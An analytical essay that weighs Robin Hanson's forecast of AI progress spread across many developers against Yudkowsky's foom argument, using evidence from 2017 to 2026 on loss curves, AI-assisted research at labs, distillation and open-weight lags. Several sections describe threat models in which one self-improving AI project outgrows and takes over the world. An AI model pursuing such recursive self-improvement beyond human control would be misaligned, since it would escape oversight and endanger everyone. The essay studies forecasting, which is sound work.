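# Robin Hanson's forecast that AI progress would be spread across many developers, tested against the rise of a few frontier labs

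## What Hanson forecast, and on what grounds

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who previously spent nine years as a computer researcher. In late 2008 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, argued at length about how advanced AI would arrive, mostly in posts on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. Hanson thought AI would improve as economies do, through many developers who learn and buy from one another. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and several later pieces. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the e-book.

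In this debate, "foom" means a very fast rise in one AI system's ability, driven by the system improving itself. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. He remarked that most critics disputed the speed. Hanson instead disputed that the growth would be local, meaning that it would happen inside one project and leave the rest of the world behind. Global growth may be just as quick, but many projects share it. Much of the argument depended on lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. Hanson also distinguished a system's architecture, which is its most important and least modular features, from its content, which is its many small modular parts, including its knowledge.

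### The claim and its conditions

In "Setting the Stage", a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson estimated a chance below 1% that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. Neither estimate covers a rich company slowly drawing ahead of its rivals in full view of them.

Three weeks later, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson described a broader scenario in which a large community of AI developers has real customers, mostly keeps to common architectural standards, and shares content. He also asked readers to suppose that architecture matters little and that AIs improve mainly by accumulating more and better content, at a rate that depends on what they already have. In that case the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, yet it "gets pretty hard to imagine one AI project zooming vastly ahead".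 Hanson thought these premises likely, but the forecast depends on them. It no longer follows if developers stop sharing or if a few design ideas turn out to matter a great deal.

The 2011 proposition was different again, because it compared AI with past revolutions. Yudkowsky defended, and Hanson opposed, the statement that first movers in an intelligence explosion (a run of AIs that each design a smarter successor) "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. That wording comes from Hanson's write-up. In the transcript, he and Yudkowsky recall a milder version, with "larger" instead of "much larger".

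Hanson did not have to argue that the gains from AI would be shared equally. On his account, farming spread about half through the first farmers taking new land and half through neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer to doing so, though it needed trading partners and others could copy it. Only the first humans displaced their rivals outright. This baseline is generous to Hanson's side, because the proposition would still be false if a few AI firms, or one country, gained as much from AI as northern Europe did from industry. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, when many more people were undecided. Hanson gave the result little weight because, he said, contrarians usually win such debates.

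### Why one project should not outrun the world

Hanson had opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools in which each type helps to improve the next, in a loop. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements private and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Such loops do occur, but they usually run out quickly. Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

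The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up in a large community of makers and users.

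Engelbart's case is a good example, but only one, and it differs from UberTool in two important ways. Engelbart showed his work to the world instead of keeping it to himself, and people made all the improvements, with the tools only assisting them. Yudkowsky emphasized the second difference.

Hanson drew his general evidence from the study of innovation, where he found that most value comes from many small gains and that advances of wide scope are rare and need many small ones to support them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a group that researches the future of AI, he said that in every academic field the few most-cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations. He also pointed to the record of the best locomotive at any given date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. The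 locomotive record is better evidence, because citations measure attention, and an idea that doubled the performance of every system in a field would not necessarily be cited in proportion.

Hanson stated the argument most plainly in a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, the blog that had hosted the original debate. He was responding to *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom took seriously the prospect of one project gaining a decisive lead. Hanson wrote that a project that cannot innovate faster than the rest of the world cannot grow faster than the world, and so cannot take it over. He accepted that better software makes it easier to write still better software, but argued that this gives a project little advantage if the effect is nearly as strong outside it. Keeping improvements secret would not solve the problem, because the project would also give up the revenue from selling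 them. He also thought a system would need thousands of good modules to innovate well in all areas, and that this was far too many for a project the size of those that had built nuclear weapons or rockets.

Hanson allowed one exception, a computer copy of a human brain, which he calls an emulation or "em". An em is of little use until it almost fully works, so he thought a sudden gain there was plausible.

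Hanson's 2014 argument relies on the project being small. He described it as starting with "a tiny fraction of world resources" and facing a world that tries just as hard to innovate and has tools about as good. Much of the argument would not apply to a lab that had a large share of the world's AI resources and private tools better than any it sold, so Hanson would need other reasons to expect its rivals to keep up.

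### The arithmetic of a takeover

Hanson tried to estimate how much architectural insight a takeover would require. He imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping it find the next. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective, which Hanson said was nowhere near enough.

In "What Core Argument?", three days later, he guessed that a takeover would need growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. He measured growth in total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. The world has roughly 10^10 people, so anything able to take it over must be about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one person, and the AI presumably starts far below one person. He equated twenty orders of magnitude with sixty doublings, but the exact figure is about 66 (20 divided by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2). Hanson's twenty insights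 would then leave 46 doublings still to find.

Sixty-six doublings in a week means one every two and a half hours, whereas the world economy takes fifteen years to double, according to the 2014 Overcoming Bias post.

These sums depend on the starting guess, which Yudkowsky rejected. He replied that it might take some years to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach advanced nanotechnology, with more growth after that. Six orders of magnitude is almost exactly twenty doublings, so the series of insights that Hanson dismissed as far too short would cover the whole range that Yudkowsky thought decisive. By either man's figures, though, one or two insights would not be enough unless they were extraordinarily powerful or set off many more.

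### What makes competitors unequal

Hanson accepted that some competitors could get ahead of others. In "Friendliness Factors", posted on 16 November 2008, he imagined several firms racing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone and listed the factors that determine how far the best will beat the rest.

| Factor | Effect on the gap between competitors |
|---|---|
| Resource variance | Widens it: unequal resources give unequal results |
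| Cumulative advantage | Widens it: past wins help a firm to win again |
| Grab it first | Widens it where seizing and defending a resource costs much less than the resource is worth |
| Competitor effort | Widens it: scores spread out as firms work longer or spend more |
| Lumpy design | Widens it: quality hangs on a few crucial choices |
| Legal barriers | Can stop firms from sharing standards, information and inputs |
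| Competitor count | With more rivals, the best leads the second best by less and the average by more |
| Interdependence | Narrows it: a winner's suppliers gain too |
| Information leaks | Narrow it: rivals copy the best |
| Shared standards | Help rivals to understand and use what leaks |
| Antitrust | May stop a few from winning too much |
| Sharing deals | Firms mind a rival's win less, and share more information |
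| Niche density | Firms in different niches may all survive |
| Quality sensitivity | Success may depend on quality strongly or weakly |
| Network effects | Users may prefer a common product whatever its quality |

Resource variance and cumulative advantage come first on the list, so the framework allowed from the start for money and computing power to be concentrated in a few firms. The entry on competitor count also distinguishes a leading group's advantage over the average developer from the gaps between its members. People often confuse the two, but a group can be far ahead of the average developer while its members stay close to one another.

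Because Hanson listed factors on both sides, the list alone fits almost any outcome, and his forecast depends on how he weighed them. He thought farming and industry had produced much less inequality than the origin of life, in which one form seems to have eliminated all others. He believed this was mainly because information had come to leak far more easily, which he expected to bode well for the future. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and proposed more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and added that he did not see AIs having more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers. Evidence from AI systems that help build their successors bears more directly on this judgement than on any other in the exchange.

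### Later restatements

Hanson's position has changed little since. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), a set of notes by the grant-maker's staff, records his view that other groups will continue to copy an innovation or supply something that complements it, as they have for most of human history. The notes also compare AI with firms. Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. Hanson expected intelligence to be similarly fragmented, so that an insight in one area would not immediately carry over to all the others. A single method that improved performance on many kinds of task at once would be evidence against this expectation.

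*The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book about a society of brain emulations, gives fifteen reasons to doubt a local intelligence explosion, which it describes as lasting "days to months". It argues, for example, that architecture has had only a modest effect in sixty years of AI research, and that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* and agreed with a reader who complained that the cited works support its assertions less strongly than their flat wording suggests.

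The 2019 interview is more useful for testing Hanson's forecast, because he told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and especially if he saw evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. He granted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but one in keeping with seventy years of computing.

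In the latest of these restatements, from about 2023, Hanson put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1%, as Hanania reported in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. The figure matches the one from 2008, but the events differ slightly, since an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful without ending the world. Hanson told Hanania that an ordinary corporation is already a kind of superintelligence, far more capable than any one person and able to improve itself, yet corporations do not take over the world.

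### Companion forecasts, and what Hanson left open

Hanson made several other predictions alongside this one, and they have done badly. In 2008 he guessed that brain emulations would arrive before hand-coded AI, in roughly two to six decades. The early end of that range is 2028, but no one has emulated a human brain, while AI built by other means has advanced a great deal. He also admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter commonsense knowledge into a computer by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Today's leading models instead learned from enormous quantities of text. Hanson's underlying idea, that a system's stock of knowledge matters more than clever design, has held up better than Cyc has.

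The 2014 Overcoming Bias post said that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and in 2019 Hanson still put human-level AI at least a century away and saw nothing special in the AI boom then under way. Progress since then makes that look like a serious misjudgement. The claim about local growth could hold at any speed, but the faster progress weakens one of its supports, the belief that intelligence consists of a great many separate parts that people can improve only piecemeal. Hanson's long timelines and his doubt about runaway projects both drew on that belief.

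Hanson gave no number of firms, no market shares and no date by which to judge the forecast. His phrase "hand-coded" also fits current AI poorly, since developers now train their systems on data and write only a small part of what those systems can do; the natural reading is that he meant any AI not copied from a brain. Above all, the forecast concerns the period when machines come to rival human ability. In the 2011 summary that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, the dispute begins once AI research "reaches a key pivotal level of development". Evidence from 2018 to 2026 can therefore test his premises about sharing, lumpiness and cumulative advantage more directly than his conclusion.

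## Yudkowsky's case for one project pulling ahead, and what AI-assisted research shows

Yudkowsky did not dispute that teams of human toolmakers had always failed to pull ahead of the rest of the world, but he argued that a self-improving AI would be different, because people who build better tools still think with the same brains. He explained how this would work in "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", two posts from early December 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted.

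### Improvement that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky sorted the causes behind any solved problem into layers. Natural selection produced the human brain, people used their brains to develop methods such as science, those methods yielded knowledge, and engineers use that knowledge to design bridges. Knowledge helps people find more knowledge, but it doesn't let engineers redesign their own brains. An AI that discovered a better way to store and retrieve memories could install it in itself, using what it learned to redesign its own mind.

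Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total returns grow in a straight line (y = mt), but if the owner reinvests it, they grow in proportion to the total so far (dy/dt = my), which is exponential. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially while brains stay the same, so he expected growth faster than exponential once the product of research also improved the researcher.

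Yudkowsky accepted that the loop might fizzle instead. EURISKO, a program by Lenat that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was the least likely outcome, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He compared this to a nuclear pile, which dies down if each neutron produces 0.9994 more on average and runs away if each produces 1.0006. Extra hardware or one deep insight might carry an AI across such a threshold. He expected the real foom when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

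Yudkowsky drew his evidence from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as a standard primate's would be at our body size, not a thousand times, so natural selection seems to have met no sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson answered that comparing brain sizes falls far short of showing this, and that earlier kinds of growth had also opened new channels for growth. He preferred concepts that economists had spent decades testing against data. Yudkowsky conceded that his equations could not predict a trajectory. His argument is a reason to expect a break with past trends, but it doesn't establish how large the break would be or when it would happen.

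Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" applied only to the final burst, after a build-up that might take years. He later corrected the impression that his argument depended entirely on speed. It would still hold for a foom lasting two years, provided no one else could catch up in that time.

### Why the gains might stay in one project

A feedback loop does not by itself widen a lead. Suppose two labs improve by the same rule and share nothing, and one starts with twice the other's ability. If growth is exponential, the leader stays exactly twice as able. If each lab instead grows in proportion to the square of its ability, the leader is six times as able as the follower by the time its own ability has grown fivefold. The follower still reaches every level after the same delay, but the gap in ability during that delay becomes much larger. Ideas that leak to the follower shrink the gap. Yudkowsky's argument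 therefore depended on improvements staying within the project that made them.

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky argued that one AI project would pull ahead because AI systems of different designs could not easily trade what they had learned. No programmer in 2008 could buy ready-made learned content and plug it into a new program, and only a few algorithms had spread widely. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a system with different code. In his 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", he argued that the richest economy does not pull steadily away from the others, because knowledge crosses borders, while early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because useful human genes never reached the chimpanzees.

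Yudkowsky also thought the first working prototype would immediately have a large advantage. Processors take billions of steps a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second, and a successful AI might spread onto thousands of times more hardware within minutes. He believed organisations that paid for secrecy could keep their secrets.

Hanson's point about feedback that works equally well outside a project also applies to self-modification. Every team can write code that modifies itself, so the ability is not exclusive to any one of them. The dispute therefore depends on whether the leader has something the others lack.

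Yudkowsky's argument from incompatible designs now looks wrong. The leading labs use the same basic kind of neural network, and anyone can download an open-weight model and build on what it has learned. He was more accurate about generality. He rejected the view, which he took to be Hanson's, that there would be many specialised AIs that match people only collectively, and today's leading models each handle a very wide range of work. But most progress before 2025 looks like an outcome he said would count partly against him, in which researchers, rather than the AI itself, push a system smoothly up to average human ability.

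### AlphaGo Zero and Hanson's tests

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It used one neural network instead of its predecessor's two, and within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, since a simple general method had quickly made centuries of Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson replied in "What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?" that success at one narrow game shows little about how many separate tools a broadly capable system needs.

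During this exchange, which ran into 2018, Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw two big lumps in a row, or if citations in machine learning were unusually uneven compared with those in other fields. Nobody appears to have published the citation comparison.

An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, bears more directly on lumpiness. They trained small models on different combinations of the publicly known model recipes and public training data for each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent of each other. This favours Hanson's view that content matters more than architecture. Patel and Han caution that the main value of model research may lie in making much larger training runs possible,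 which cannot be measured in a small experiment. Insights that labs have kept secret also cannot be detected in an experiment with public recipes.

Two big lumps in a row may already have happened. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, though one of its four measures showed no such change. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration may have been a cluster of smaller advances, because several things happened within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. The second possible lump is a sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

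### The pretraining-loss records

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to each word or word fragment that actually comes next. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased model has reached 0.732, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). The typical probability given to the correct next fragment therefore rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to 48% with the unreleased model.

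Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, excluding the unreleased model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

The steep line covers less than a year, and the slow one partly reflects OpenAI's own difficulties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the steep fall in loss came after OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and unused computing capacity all at once. If so, OpenAI is catching up and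 the fall should slow down, whereas a fall caused by AI-driven research could continue or steepen.

OpenAI's chart does not show which of these explanations is right, because it plots loss against date rather than the computing power used in training. Another weakness is that the test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into fragments, which could distort the early slope but would not produce a break in 2026.

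A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls also does not mean a sevenfold change in how fast ability grows. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Capability can also rise with little change in loss. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

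Pachocki wanted labs to adopt common limits based on loss. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan objected to basing limits on loss, pointing out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. As Lorica notes, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

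Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* analyzes 19 open-weight reasoning models and shows that loss can miss much of the progress in capability. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. In Ivanov's extreme example of how loss can mislead, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but may be as capable as any other.

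The OpenAI and Anthropic loss curves cannot show which company is ahead, because loss depends on the test text and on how each model splits that text into tokens. They are better evidence of how each company's own models have changed.

### How much of the research AI now does

AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, but research also involves choosing questions, designing experiments and judging results. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, according to *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

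The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it from growing.

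This is the feedback Yudkowsky described, at an early stage and with people still in the loop. It has not stalled as EURISKO did, but a doubling of speed is far from a foom, and models remain weak at some of the work he thought would set one off. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is hard to check automatically whether a research question is good, so reinforcement learning has improved models less at choosing questions than at coding and mathematics.

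### One lab or several

METR's estimate and the break in the loss data both concern one company. In a reply to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) compared the labs on a public capability index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, nostalgebraist suggests. If so, much of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI assistance came from a method spreading from one lab to another, as Hanson would expect. However, the public data are sparse, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

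The acceleration extends beyond one lab. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took turns holding the record score on Epoch AI's index during 2025. This fits a contest among a few leaders better than a single runaway project, though it is weak evidence about the many developers outside that group.

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side is that labs keep some of their work secret. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Labs also use models internally before releasing them, and including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Hanson assumed in 2014 that the outside world had tools about as good as the project's own, which is no longer a safe assumption. However, labs can withhold information for a few months much more easily than they can withhold it permanently.

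In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all six forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. By this they mean the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The slowest of their simple extrapolations gives mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the six had given only even odds of reaching that point before 2029, and METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, the new forecast is probably too early. The forecasters also think China could probably steal the training recipe, so the advance could spread to other developers even if it comes this soon. And because the forecast is about speed, even the 2027 date would be compatible with Hanson's view that growth would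 be global, if several labs got there within a few months of one another and kept learning from each other afterwards.

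## Whether advances spread between labs and into open-weight models

Yudkowsky thought that knowledge would stay in the project that produced it, and the variety of AI designs in 2008 was only one of his reasons. He argued that even two AIs of the same design, each seeing an apple for the first time, would form their own concepts of it, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson quoted this passage and answered it in "Shared AI Wins", a post of 6 December 2008. He wrote that new technologies start in many styles and then converge on one that later seems obvious. Once standards settle, competitors work on small variations, and the market pushes those who keep odd standards to the margins. He argued that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can share improvements.

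Hanson was right about convergence. The leading labs now share a neural network design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. But in the same post he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture". Today's models come close to that description. In Hanson's defence, most of the data is human writing, and he added in the comments that an AI would need to inherit much of what humanity already knows.

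### A scoring of the debate

The 2023 LessWrong essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions in the debate that events had since tested, based on whether a follower of Yudkowsky or of Hanson would have been more surprised by each outcome.

| Prediction, worded so that Yudkowsky agrees | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | Modern systems have no need of its contents |
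| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little | Both men gave very wide ranges of dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers adapt, reuse and even average trained networks |
| Improvements in one project will not help others much | Hanson | A better transformer helps with speech, images and text |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson | Progress since 2012 has relied on ever larger training runs |
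| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Unclear, perhaps Hanson | AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but language models need vast amounts of human text |
| Simple architectures will generalise widely | Unclear | Yudkowsky does not seem to have clearly predicted this in the debate |

The author judged Yudkowsky most harshly on compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Anyone who believed him would have been astonished to see training compute double every six months from 2012 to 2020. Overall, the author thought Hanson had done a little better, though weighting the topics differently could give anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

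One reviewer of the essay later argued that if people still dispute how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. A second reviewer valued the exercise but thought the author had misread the current evidence in several places. The essay's tally also counts one success almost twice, because the two items on sharing are so similar. It covers only side predictions, since nothing by 2023 had tested whether a single AI could outgrow the world.

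### How advances travel

Because the labs use the same basic design, a technique that one publishes will often work for the others. Some Chinese developers still publish a great deal. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it also published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI.

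Advances spread most fully through downloadable weights, because a developer who downloads a model gets what it has learned as well as its design. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, reportedly built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's models (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*).

Developers can also copy a model whose weights are secret through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. This can work even if the two models have quite different internal concepts, because the second model learns from ordinary text. In April 2026 the White House's science office warned that foreign groups, mostly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale through proxy accounts. The chairs of two congressional committees went further in November,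 when House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their joint finding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Both chairs want restrictions on Chinese AI, and the effect of distillation is hard to separate from that of Chinese developers' own research.

Kimi K3 performs much worse at hacking than its general scores suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible explanation. This would make sense if American labs block most answers about hacking, since others would have little to copy. Distillation may therefore be better for keeping up than for overtaking, and it cannot be used on models that outsiders have no access to.

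### What slows them down

The leading American labs now disclose much less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 did neither. Epoch AI's data on recent models include a training compute estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but not for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Meta once supplied the strongest American open-weight models, its Llama series, but when it released Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered the model only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's capability index, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had first reached two months earlier. The best open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, open-weight models would have been only about two months behind. The lag therefore partly reflects what companies choose to release,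 as well as how long others need to catch up.

Chinese developers may become less open too. Z.ai (Zhipu) announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but released the weights only after two weeks of safety testing with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The congressional report says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

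### How long rivals have taken

The table shows how long it took a rival, and then an open-weight model, to reach about the level of several leading OpenAI models.

| OpenAI model | Released | Rival at about that level | Open-weight model at about that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, August 2021 (14 months) | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 (23 months) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (9 months) | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (16 months) |
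| o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4 months) | DeepSeek-R1 (4 months) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (3 months) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (8 months) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, already level | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 (6 months) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, already level | GLM-5.2, June 2026 (3 months) |

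The early rows are the least certain, because the judgements that rivals had caught up with GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from the rivals' own developers. Meta also gave the full OPT-175B only to researchers who asked for it. The judgement that R1 rivalled o1 comes from a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which put R1's cost at a thirtieth of o1's. The later rivals are level with OpenAI's models on Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.2 appears twice because two measures place it differently.

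Even so, the leading labs now match each other much faster than they once did. Rivals needed more than a year to match GPT-3, but Google had reached the level of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 before OpenAI released them. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so none of the three labs had a clear lead over the other two. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the frontier in November was still largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

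Open-weight models also caught up much faster after GPT-3, but their lag has not fallen steadily since R1. Gul points out that dozens of Chinese companies now make competitive models. One, the food-delivery firm Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. This group of companies is much closer to Hanson's community of developers than the American frontier is.

### How evaluators measure the gap

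The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the results. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI then looks for the earlier American model with about the same ability as the model it is evaluating.

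By this method, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model seemed only about two months behind. The gap was small on well-known tests such as GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on it and GPT-5.5 96%. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, where the scores were 44% and 78%. Over all the tests, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about fourteen times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

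Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. Yet *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. That analysis measures the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well on an index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. It doesn't measure how far closed models have advanced since that earlier release. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

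Epoch AI's general estimate has the same problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months and the average gap at 8 points on its index. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by a similar amount, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A four-month lag therefore does not mean that followers could catch up with today's leaders in four months.

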